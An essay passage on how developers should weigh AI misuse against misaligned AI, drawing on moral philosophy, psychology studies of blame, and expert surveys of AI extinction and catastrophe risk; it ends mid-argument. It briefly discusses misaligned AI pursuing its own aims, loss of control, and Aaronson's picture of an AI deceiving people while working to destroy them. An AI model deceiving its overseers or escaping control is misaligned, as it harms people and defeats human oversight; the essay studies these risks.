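A developer can be to blame for the misuse of its model even when the user is fully to blame for the crime, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide between them. Suppose a mining company keeps explosives in an unlocked shed near a town, and a thief uses them to blow up a bus. The thief is fully to blame for the murders, but the company is still to blame for leaving the shed unlocked, because it could have foreseen a theft and easily prevented it. Likewise, a developer whose model would help people make a nerve agent has a duty to restrict that help before anyone asks for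 it.

This duty has limits. A manufacturer of kitchen knives needn't investigate its customers, although some of them will stab people. Knives have many good uses, a murderer who is refused one can easily find another, and checking every buyer would cost a great deal and prevent little. The duty is stronger when a product allows people to do much more harm than they otherwise could and its maker can effectively prevent this. A developer who can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them has more control than a knife manufacturer. A developer who publishes a model for anybody to download gives up much of that control, and so must consider the danger before publishing.

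The duty therefore arises in both misuse and misalignment because the developer made the system. How much work each problem deserves depends on how likely and serious the harm is, and on what precautions would achieve. A company can't put misaligned systems second on the ground that malice is worse, any more than the guard could neglect the floor because there was a murderer in the building. Nor could it make up for neglecting either problem by donating to asteroid research, since the people its system endangered would be no safer.

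Constraints apply to each agent separately, which is why Segev's bystander had no special reason to stop the pusher. It is also why a developer has a strong reason to control its own system. Some developers say that if they stopped, a more reckless competitor would build the same system. This may be true, and it is relevant to whether stopping would do any good, but a company may not expose people to an unreasonable risk just because another company would expose them to a greater one. Similarly, an arms dealer may not sell a rifle to a man who says he plans to murder someone, even if the shop next door would sell it to him.

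Douglas's objection is weaker here than it is against Pogge. It mainly targets whole institutional schemes, with their laws and procedures. He allows that a company may be an agent, though this is controversial, and the directors and engineers who decide to release a system certainly are. The duty to avoid harm is also easier to justify than the duty to repair it, and he notes that someone can accept the first while rejecting the second.

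The two judgments support a similar view by analogy, since the Convention binds states, not companies, and neither case was about software. The Court held that a state's duty to protect life extends to any activity, "whether public or not", that may endanger it. For dangerous activities, states must regulate licensing, operation and supervision, and must require everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect the public. The Court also stressed the public's right to information, and insisted on criminal investigations after deaths from such activities because public authorities are often the only ones who know enough to establish what went wrong. With AI, the developer will often have that knowledge, which strengthens the case for requiring developers to disclose what they know about their systems.

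Companies in many industries take a risk and pay compensation if it goes wrong. That arrangement works only if there are survivors to pay and a company or state left to pay them. The developer of a system that might kill everyone can't rely on compensation or insurance, so it has to meet its whole duty before the system can do that damage.

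## What studies show about reactions to human-caused harm

Philosophers who write about malice often rely on intuitions about invented cases, such as Segev's accident victim who loses an extra finger. Psychologists and economists have put similar cases to larger groups. Most of their studies find that people react more strongly to a harm when a person caused it. But the studies measured different reactions, and thinking a harm is *larger* because someone intended it is different from being willing to pay more to prevent it.

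### Intended harm and the size of the damage

Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, tested whether people see an intended harm as larger than an identical unintended one. Eighty participants read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Some read that he had invested badly on purpose, so that the employees would work harder for profits later, and others read that he had made a mistake. The employees lost the same amount either way. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who read that he had done it on purpose rated the harm 39 percent larger, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

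That rating may have been reasonable. An employee whose boss cuts her pay on purpose may feel betrayed or expect him to do it again, so she may really be worse off.

This explanation is less plausible for a second experiment. Fifty-five people read about a water shortage and then watched the damages appear one after another on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for lost crops. They then estimated the total, which was $2,862. Those who thought nobody had intended the shortage guessed $2,753 on average, while those who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose guessed an average of $5,120, 79 percent too high.

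Accounts of the comparison group differ. In Scientific American's version, these participants read that a man had diverted the river by accident, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes a natural drought. The correct total was the same either way. The association adds that people still overestimated when the researchers paid them to be accurate or gave them a separate space to enter punitive damages.

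Ames and Fiske attribute the error to a desire to blame. People who want to punish someone build a case against him, and a bigger loss strengthens that case. The groups were small, and an official using a spreadsheet would not make such large errors adding up a list. But he might still exaggerate damage he has to estimate by judgement, such as the effect of an attack on trade.

Scientific American also describes experiments in which a nurse unplugs the food supply of Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Participants credited Ann with more mental capacities when the nurse did this intentionally. In other versions, Ann was a robot or a corpse, and participants again thought she was more aware if someone had mistreated her. Mistreating a corpse can't make it conscious, so here too the mistreatment led people to a false belief about the victim.

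### The same loss from people and from nature

Across four experiments in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014), people judged the same harm more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. In one comparison, as worded in Siegrist (2018), one group read that oil leaking from a platform had killed more than 1,200 birds, and another read that oil from natural seeps in the seabed had killed the same number. People also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. The feelings that the hazards aroused statistically accounted for the difference in how people judged the outcomes, and Siegrist and Sütterlin call the result a bias.

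*The judged seriousness of an environmental loss is a matter of what caused it* divides human causes more finely. Participants judged how serious it was to lose, for example, a herd of elk or a large stand of trees. They thought the same loss was most serious when it came from illegal behaviour or carelessness, only slightly less serious when it came from economic and population growth, and much less serious when it came from a natural event.

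Growth that drives out a herd of elk is a structural harm. The people who buy the new houses don't hate elk, and many would be sorry to learn that the herd was gone. If participants had mainly been reacting to malice or indifference, they should have rated growth about the same as natural events. They rated it close to crime instead, so human origin seems to have mattered far more than anyone's attitude. This evidence gives little support for putting special weight on malice and indifference, though it might support putting special weight on all human causes.

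Part of the gap may also come from leniency towards nature. *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* proposes that people with a Romantic view of nature judge natural hazards more gently and man-made ones more severely. Some people go further and believe that nature is benevolent. A survey of 301 adults in five American states that often have disasters, described in WashU Olin's *Natural disaster survivors still believe in nature's benevolence* (2025), suggests that living through a disaster does not weaken this belief. If people excuse a flood because they think nature means well, they are mistaken, since a flood has no intentions. Showing that people's view of nature affects how they react to a natural disaster would require an experiment that changed their view and then measured their reaction.

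### The price of preventing a death

Economists often measure how much people value safety by asking what they would give up for it. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $60 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $6 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call this sum the value per statistical life.

Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, sought a dollar value for preventing a death that the United States could use to assess security rules. Their base value was $6.5 million, derived mostly from the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. They then reviewed 15 studies of how people value different risks and concluded that the value for terrorism might be the same or up to twice as high.

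Only one of the 15 studies dealt with terrorism. The economist W. Kip Viscusi (2009) asked 1,108 Americans to choose between policies that cost the same but prevented different numbers of deaths from terrorist attacks and traffic accidents. He also compared natural disasters with traffic accidents in this way. People valued preventing a death from terrorism about twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster.

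This looks like a cause weight of 2 for malice, but the same people valued preventing traffic deaths about as highly as preventing terrorism deaths. Bad drivers are sometimes careless but rarely want to kill anyone. People may value preventing traffic deaths partly out of self-interest, since most are in more danger from cars than from terrorists. But self-interest doesn't explain the whole pattern. According to the account from Vanderbilt Law School, even people at little risk from terrorism valued preventing it much more than preventing natural disasters. Viscusi also found signs that people held disaster victims partly responsible for living in dangerous places. Robinson and colleagues add that, in his survey, Viscusi reminded people of the deaths on 11 September 2001 before asking about terrorism, which might have affected their answers.

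Other results make malice look even less important. A British study in the same review compared several causes of death with pedestrian accidents. Murder, drowning and fires at home had weights between 0.8 and 1.9, compared with 5.8 for fires in public places and 8.7 for rail accidents. In Japan, people valued preventing a death from a nuclear disaster 60 times as highly as preventing one from the routine use of fossil fuels. Robinson and colleagues set aside these very high ratios because people had probably not grasped how small the risks were. Malice alone doesn't determine the value either. A survey summarized by Newswise found that people valued preventing deaths in mass shootings more highly than preventing deaths from international terrorism, although both kinds of attacker mean to kill.

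Even with a weight of 2, the result would depend mostly on the other terms in the calculation. Jeffrey Friedman's *Priorities for Preventive Action* puts US spending on fighting terrorism at over $100 billion a year. At $6.5 million a life, that spending would have to prevent about 15,400 deaths a year to be worth its cost in lives alone, or about 7,700 if the value were doubled. This calculation leaves out the damage and fear that the spending also prevents, but a government can't learn from a survey about malice how many lives its airport checks save.

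### Terrorism, cancer and public priorities

Ames and Fiske suggest that governments may spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism, compared with what they spend on malnutrition or global warming, because intent makes the harm seem bigger. Friedman, a political scientist, tested a more general version of this idea and found little support for it.

He surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 deadly risks. Each person compared 60 pairs of risks. Depending on the question, they chose which risk had killed more Americans in the past year, which was more unfair to its victims, which the government had more responsibility to reduce, or which the government should spend more on.

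People were fairly good at comparing deaths. They answered 72 percent of these comparisons correctly, and the correlation between the perceived and actual rankings was 0.82. They ranked terrorism 51st for deaths, near bicycle accidents and tornadoes, but third for spending. They also thought it more unfair to its victims than anything except child abuse, and ranked it second only to nuclear war as a responsibility of government.

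Perceived harm alone explained about a third of the variation in spending priorities. Adding the judgements about unfairness and responsibility raised this to 83 percent. The pattern was similar for Republicans and Democrats. People also gave almost the same order of priorities when Friedman asked where the government should spend an *extra* billion dollars, so the pattern didn't arise merely because they wanted to keep up existing defences against terrorism.

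These findings are compatible with the river experiment. The death tolls of the risks on Friedman's list vary by many orders of magnitude, so someone could overestimate deaths from terrorism by a factor of two and still rank it far below cancer. But a mistake of that size can't be the main reason people want to spend so much on terrorism, because they put it high on the list while knowing it kills few people.

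Friedman's results don't show that people put malice first, either. Cancer and heart disease were the top two priorities for spending, air pollution was sixth, nuclear war 21st and warfare 24th. In a follow-up survey, people judged a risk's unfairness partly by whether someone had inflicted it deliberately, but also by how much control the victims had and how much they suffered. A child with leukaemia has little control over her illness and suffers a great deal, so her death can seem very unfair even though nobody caused it.

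### Why donors give more after natural disasters

Donors seem to have the opposite preference. In *Donating to disaster victims*, Zagefka, Noor and colleagues (2011) varied the cause of a fictitious disaster in an experiment with 76 people, then studied 219 more. Participants were more willing to donate when the disaster was natural than when people had caused it. *Belief in a Just What?* cites similar findings that disasters attributed to nature drew more altruism and community support.

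These findings are mostly compatible, because donations help people after a disaster, while Viscusi asked about preventing deaths. Someone outraged by a civil war can want her government to prevent the next one but still donate to earthquake victims, because she fears that a militia would steal any food she paid for in the war zone. She may also think that those who started the war should pay for the damage.

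Another reason Zagefka and colleagues found is that donors were more inclined to blame the victims of man-made disasters for their situation. A donor may see people in a war zone as belonging to one of the sides. This fits surprisingly well with Viscusi's results, because his respondents seem to have partly blamed people who live where hurricanes strike. In both studies, sympathy fell when victims seemed responsible for their own trouble, and the cause of the disaster mattered partly because it affected who seemed responsible.

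The donations are evidence against the idea that people care more about every harm with a human cause. They would also be a poor guide to policy, since a child in a famine is equally hungry whether a drought or a blockade caused it.

### The same harm from a person and from a machine

Comparisons between people and nature can't show how anyone would react to autonomous AI. *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by César Hidalgo and colleagues, provides more relevant evidence. It reports experiments in which people read about the same act by either a person or a machine. In one scenario, a tsunami approaches a town, and a politician or an algorithm can either save half the residents for certain or try to save everyone with a 50 percent chance of success. When the gamble failed, people judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician. The researchers concluded that people tend to judge humans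 by their intentions and machines by their results, so the politician gets some credit for trying to save everyone.

People sometimes judge machines less harshly than humans. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues asked people about hiring decisions that discriminated by gender. Across eight studies, participants were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decision, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company liable. That second reaction is worrying because the company chose the program, and a woman denied a job loses just as much whether a program or a manager discriminated against her.

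If these reactions carried over to advanced AI, people might feel less anger at a misaligned system than at a murderer who used AI, and blame its developer too little. But they might also judge the system severely if it killed people, because they would consider only the result. Both sets of experiments concerned limited systems and asked for judgements after the event, so they don't show which danger people would rather prevent.

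In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that participants worried more about immediate harms from AI, such as bias and misinformation, than about existential risks. Reading about existential risks raised their concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about immediate harms. These categories sort dangers by how soon they may come and how large they are, so they don't separate misuse from autonomous AI. For example, a program can be biased without anyone misusing it, and a terrorist using an AI system might cause an existential catastrophe.

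### Errors and values

Whether these reactions should guide policy depends on which part of the calculation for the next unit of effort they affect. If people misjudge the damage, their estimate of the loss is wrong and we should correct it. A preference about causes affects the cause weight instead, and counting the damage can't show that preference to be false. Someone who lets the same anger affect both will count it twice. If she overestimates the loss by 79 percent and then applies a cause weight of 1.5, she treats the harm as almost 2.7 times as important as an accident that did the same damage.

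One way to tell the two apart is to give people the facts and ask whether they should change their answer. A participant who guessed $5,120 for the water shortage should change her answer once she has the list and a calculator, because the intention behind the shortage destroyed no extra crops. People who regard the reactions as biases can therefore cite this experiment and the one about the corpse.

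They can't rely on Friedman's survey in the same way. Most of his respondents already had a fairly good idea of how few Americans die in terrorist attacks, so telling them wouldn't change their minds. Anyone who thinks the respondents are wrong to rank terrorism third has to argue with them about fairness or the duties of government.

The oil spill is a harder case. Siegrist and Sütterlin call it a bias to judge the two spills differently, but this assumes that only the dead birds should count. Participants might have been judging the whole event, including a company's failure to maintain its platform. The fact that feelings produced the difference doesn't make it a bias, since feelings also lead people to judge a massacre worse than a traffic jam, which nobody calls a bias.

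The participant may also have been thinking about the future. A leaking platform suggests that other platforms may leak and that inspections could prevent it. That would be a good reason to act, but it concerns the size and preventability of later harm, so it doesn't support giving harm extra weight because of its cause. An experiment could test this explanation by telling people that the company has closed the platform and that no others like it exist. If people then rated the two harms equally, the cause would have mattered only as evidence of future harm.

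Disrespect is a better candidate for a value that people track. It could explain why they find terrorism so unfair, and why a deliberate pay cut seems worse than a mistaken one. It explains less about the birds, because hardly anyone thinks an oil company disrespects them, and it doesn't explain why people place such a high value on preventing rail accidents.

Friedman acknowledges that people may call a risk unfair to justify a policy they favour for other reasons, much as Ames and Fiske's participants inflated the damage to justify blame. Even a sincere value may be mistaken. If surveys found that people cared twice as much about victims who looked like them, we would not double the value of those lives. An elected government has reason to take into account surveys showing that many people give some weight to the cause of a harm, but such surveys can't show that the weight is correct.

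Nearly all of the experiments also deal with small harms, and intent may matter less when a harm is severe. *Which Matters More* (Li, Xiao and Sun, 2025) found that a person's intention was a stronger predictor of blame when the outcome was minor than when it was serious. The study measured blame, not judgements of how bad the outcome was. But if those judgements follow the same pattern, it would be a mistake to apply a weight of 2 from a survey about ordinary terrorist attacks to human extinction.

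## How probable natural, human-caused and AI catastrophes are

Estimates of the risk of human extinction are a thousand times higher for some dangers than for others. Where the gap is that large, giving harm from malice twice the weight of other harm would do little to change which danger ranks higher. Researchers can estimate the risk from natural hazards using a very long record, but for nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI they mostly have to rely on judgement, and their judgements conflict.

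### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and no asteroid, eruption or disease has killed them all. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this fact to set an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including undiscovered ones.

Suppose natural causes have the same chance, *m*, of ending humanity in any year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − *m*, so the chance of surviving 200,000 years in a row is:

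*(1 − m)^200,000*

The larger *m* is, the luckier humanity must have been to survive. Setting the expression equal to 0.1 gives the *m* that would make its survival a one-in-ten event. Because *m* is tiny, the solution is approximately the natural logarithm of 10 divided by the number of years: 2.303 / 200,000 = 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000. For a one-in-a-million event, the logarithm is 13.8, so *m* is 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,500.

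Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the same limits but round 14,500 down to 14,000. They think a natural risk above 1 in 87,000 a year is unlikely and one above 1 in 14,000 is almost impossible. Over a century, these limits come to about 1 in 870 and 1 in 140. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the 1 in 87,000 limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

The one-in-ten limit means that a species facing a higher risk would last this long less than one time in ten. It doesn't mean there is a 90 percent chance that the true risk is lower. Calculating a probability for the risk itself requires assuming how likely each value of *m* was before looking at the record.

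This calculation is also subject to survivorship bias, because only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can do it. If developing science takes a very long time, every species that does the calculation will find that it has a long record of survival, even if nearly all similar species died out.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that a high extinction risk would still show in a short record of survival. Suppose species typically die out after 1,000 years, and science typically takes a million years to develop. The few species that developed science before dying out would mostly have done so unusually early, so they would find a record of only about 1,000 years. Humanity's record is 200 times as long. If science can arise by chance at any time, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two, at worst raising 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

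The reply fails if science always takes about 200,000 years, because humanity's record would then be the same whether the risk was high or low. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 485 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Someone who believes humanity was that lucky must also believe that an early start for science was even less likely, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider overconfident. They point out that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

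Other evidence fits the limits and is less prone to this bias. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years. If every such eruption caused extinction, the yearly risk would be above the limit of 1 in 87,000, though still below 1 in 14,000. But people survived the most severe eruption of the last two million years.

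The calculation applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen, and some natural risks may have grown. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have died out in one valley. An asteroid that exploded over Siberia in 1908 flattened 2,000 square kilometres of forest, and the London Review of Books' *Paradoxes of planetary defence* suggests that the same explosion fifty years later might have started a nuclear war.

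The limits also apply only to extinction, not to how often a natural disaster might kill a tenth of humanity, since people could have survived many such disasters. The Black Death, for example, killed at least a third of Europe's population. Natural pandemics therefore matter more in a comparison of disasters on that scale than in a comparison of extinction risks.

Humanity has no such record with nuclear weapons. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was more than four times 1 in 14,000, the limit they consider nearly certain for natural extinction. But 1962 was unusually dangerous, and one in a thousand is only an assumption. If an average year is a tenth as dangerous, the risk is about 1 in 30,000,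 which is below that limit but still well above the natural risk estimated from the two-million-year record.

### The asteroid-deflection dilemma

Defences against natural dangers can give people new ways to cause harm. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

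They gave rough figures for how often natural impacts happen:

- about every 1,000 years, an object a few tens of metres wide hits with the energy of the largest nuclear weapon ever detonated
- about every 10,000 years, an object 200 metres wide hits and may affect the global climate
- about every million years, an object 2.5 kilometres wide hits with tens of times the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal

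They put the threshold for a global catastrophe at an object about 1.5 kilometres wide. If such an impact happens every 500,000 years and kills 1.5 billion people, it causes an average of 3,000 deaths a year. Smoking was killing about 3 million people a year at the time. Sagan and Ostro accepted that the end of civilisation might be a different kind of loss, but thought we should then compare asteroids with other threats to civilisation, such as new pandemics.

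They discussed setting off a series of nuclear explosions near the asteroid, each changing its orbit slightly. They calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could make the asteroid 1991 OA hit the Earth in 2070. Among the hundred or so large asteroids then known, only about one a century would pass close enough to be used this way, but astronomers expected to find about 2,000. With a nearly complete list, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable asteroid and send it towards the Earth.

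Suppose an asteroid defence would stop every large asteroid, removing a risk of 1 in 500,000 a year, and a deliberate impact would do as much damage as a natural one. The defence then makes people safer only if the yearly chance of someone misusing it is below 1 in 500,000. If a telescope survey has already found 95 percent of the dangerous asteroids and none of those is on course to hit the Earth, the remaining risk is about 1 in 10 million a year, and misuse would have to be less likely than that.

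Sagan and Ostro therefore favoured surveying asteroids first and developing the means to deflect them only after finding a dangerous one, which would probably leave decades to prepare. This plan works less well for comets from the outer solar system, which may give only months of warning. They estimated that all comets together may account for up to a quarter of the serious danger.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone would use an asteroid as a weapon. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an essay on asteroids and other small bodies in the solar system, points out that defending is easier than attacking, because a defender can push an asteroid almost anywhere while an attacker has to hit the Earth. The attack would also take months or longer, so other countries might see the asteroid coming and deflect it. A government trying to win a war would have little use for a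 weapon that could ruin its own harvests, and a person who wanted to kill everyone could make a biological weapon much more cheaply.

Sagan and Ostro accepted that aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one, but not orders of magnitude harder. They conceded that other countries might detect the explosions, although an attacker might hide some of them behind the asteroid. Their main worry was about someone like Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what Germans needed to survive. A threat of retaliation might not stop such a person, and neither would damage to his own country.

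The objections make asteroid weapons seem unlikely, but the natural risk is tiny too. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, one of Snyder-Beattie's co-authors, calls a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but says it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. The case for putting the human danger first here rests on malicious people gaining a new tool, since for 200,000 years they had no way to change an asteroid's orbit.

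### Ord's estimates from 2020

*The Precipice* also gives Ord's estimates of the chance that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Danger | Chance in the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| All natural risks together | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Misaligned AI | about 1 in 10 |

Besides extinction, these chances cover a permanent collapse or loss of freedom that people survive. The natural figure agrees with the survival record, since 1 in 10,000 a century is about 1 in a million a year. The other figures are one informed person's judgement. Ord wrote the book before the COVID-19 pandemic and more than two years before ChatGPT's release. He warned that any figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

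That margin hardly affects the comparison with natural risks. Even if engineered pandemics were a third as likely as Ord thought and natural risks three times as likely, engineered pandemics would still be about 37 times as dangerous. But the same margin could eliminate the gap between engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Ord's figures therefore don't support putting malicious people before autonomous AI, and only weakly support the reverse.

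### Newer estimates of the danger from AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied. After removing those invited by mistake, AI Impacts analyzed answers from 1,580 people.

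The survey asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a year earlier the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. The question had no end date, so someone could answer 10 percent while expecting neither outcome for 200 years.

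Researchers' estimates also vary widely around the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers answered 1 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that the policy should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2 percent or 17 percent, which is to make that chance far smaller. This is a fair argument for acting in either case, but the difference still matters when dividing money between AI and other dangers.

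People who choose to take part in a survey may also differ from those who don't. Before the discussion at a public event on AI at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a slightly reworded version of the AI Impacts question was 50 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, because those companies now publish less.

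Some people at those companies give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50 percent, with no date given, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three estimates differ in their time frames and conditions, and people with striking opinions are more likely to make the news.

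The Forecasting Research Institute uses a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. In May and June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. It described two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

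| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, the median expert estimated a 15 percent chance by 2100 if progress is rapid. The institute also calculated AI's share of each person's total risk estimate. Among experts, the median share was about 67 percent with rapid progress and about 30 percent with slow progress. Some experts said that AI was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. If someone uses AI to design a virus, for example, the deaths could count as both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic.

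*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a late 2025 Delphi study of 272 experts, who gave estimates over several rounds and could revise them after seeing the group's answers. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But the study counted financial losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as more than a million deaths or severe but less tangible harm, so its figures can be much higher than the institute's without contradicting them.

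The two groups do seem to disagree, though. The institute's median expert put the chance of an AI event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 percent. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16 percent by 2031, although multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate. The Delphi experts gave about 21 percent to a single kind of AI risk by 2030, with a much higher threshold for deaths and the same threshold for financial damage. They also counted harm that is hard to measure, which may explain part of the gap.

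### Misuse and loss of control

Most of these forecasts combine misuse with loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses them separately but doesn't assign a probability to either, and it notes that experts disagree widely about loss of control.

The best evidence for putting misuse first comes from another question in the AI Impacts survey, about scenarios in the next thirty years. About 70 percent of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups getting powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. But these answers measure concern rather than probability. A researcher can be more concerned about an engineered virus because she thinks it is likely to kill thousands of people, while still thinking that a misaligned AI is more likely to kill everyone.

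One result in the 2023 survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) seems to point the other way. Some respondents got a version of the extinction question that named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Their median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for the general question. Loss of control can't be more likely than all AI causes together, so either the wording affected people's answers or the groups differed by chance. Either way, we can't use the survey to work out how much of the general risk comes from loss of control.

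In the Delphi study, the two kinds of risk most likely to cause a catastrophe were dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 percent, and weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0 percent, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. These categories don't separate harm caused by people from harm caused by autonomous AI, because the first covers misuse, misalignment and accidents. The half-point difference is also too small to mean much.

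The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was asked how an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would come about. Panelists most often mentioned AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponization of AI by people ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. This counts somewhat against the idea that malice is the main danger, but people carry out many cyberattacks on purpose. An infrastructure error may also involve neither malice nor an AI pursuing its own aims.

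If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median estimate was also about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. This is a serious human-caused danger and more likely than the mass deaths in the institute's other question, but most authoritarian governments eventually end.

None of the respondents in these studies estimated the probabilities of equally large catastrophes from both misuse and autonomous AI. A better survey would have respondents estimate the probability of one outcome, such as the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, from each of three causes: people using AI to bring it about, an AI system pursuing aims nobody gave it, and an accident. It would also need a rule for classifying mixed cases, such as a terrorist releasing an AI system that he can't control.

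### Old malice and new technology

For extinction, there is a strong case for putting human-made dangers before natural ones. Humanity's long survival limits how high the natural risk could be, and the human-made risk is probably much higher, although its size is a matter of judgement. Similar reasoning doesn't justify putting malicious people before autonomous AI, because AI is human-made too.

People have always been malicious and indifferent, so humanity's survival also puts an upper limit on the extinction risk from malice when people had only spears and fire. If that risk had been above 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would almost certainly not have survived. The risk from people is higher now because they have new weapons, even if they are no crueler than before.

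Autonomous AI is new in the same way. Humanity has no long record of surviving systems that can plan and act without direction, so we can't estimate their risk from the low extinction rate from asteroids and volcanoes. Calling autonomous AI an impersonal danger because it feels no hatred doesn't justify giving it the low probability of an asteroid impact, which is based on the length of humanity's survival record.

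## The argument that the danger in AI is human frailty

Some writers would give priority to dangers from people because they think AI is dangerous mainly when the people who build, sell, regulate and use it are careless, greedy, short-sighted or cruel. They think a society that dealt with those failings would have little left to fear from machines acting on their own. They don't claim that malice makes a death worse.

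### People with AI and AI alone

One common reason for putting human dangers first is that they will come sooner. Lazar and colleagues, for example, expect the "rogue human" before the rogue AI. They also think the history of technology shows that the greatest risks come from people who use it to gather power and wealth. In 2023, AI executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar and colleagues point out that these executives were best placed to gather power through AI, and that the regulations they asked for would have strengthened their position.

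In *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, divided the people who worry about AI into two camps named after branches of Judaism. The Orthodox, as he described them, worry almost entirely about an AI that deceives people while it works to destroy them. He counted himself among the Reform, who worry at least as much about bad people using powerful AI as a weapon, and who expect this to threaten humanity's existence much earlier than a deceptive AI would.

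Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied under the post that the gap might be about a year. He guessed there was a 5 percent chance that people would destroy the world with AI during that year, and thought the danger from misaligned AI was much higher.

Even if Aaronson was right about which danger comes first, that danger shouldn't automatically get priority. Work on controlling autonomous systems may have to start first if those methods take longer to develop than defences against human attackers. Similarly, a farmer who expects locusts in May and drought in July should start on the well first if it takes six months to dig.

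Lazar and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to begin with existing systems and their immediate successors because researchers can study them. They thought most signatories of the statement believed that runaway AI would require a scientific advance nobody could anticipate, and it is hard to prepare for something nobody can describe. Their advice was sensible in 2023, but it gives less reason to set autonomous AI aside now that existing systems include agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

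### Whether a machine would want to harm anyone

In *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer says he thinks machines are unlikely to turn against people. He observes that a chatbot converts a prompt into numbers, multiplies and adds them, and converts the result back into text. A person could do the same calculations by hand for a million years without understanding the text, so Huemer sees no reason to think that the chatbot understands it or wants anything.

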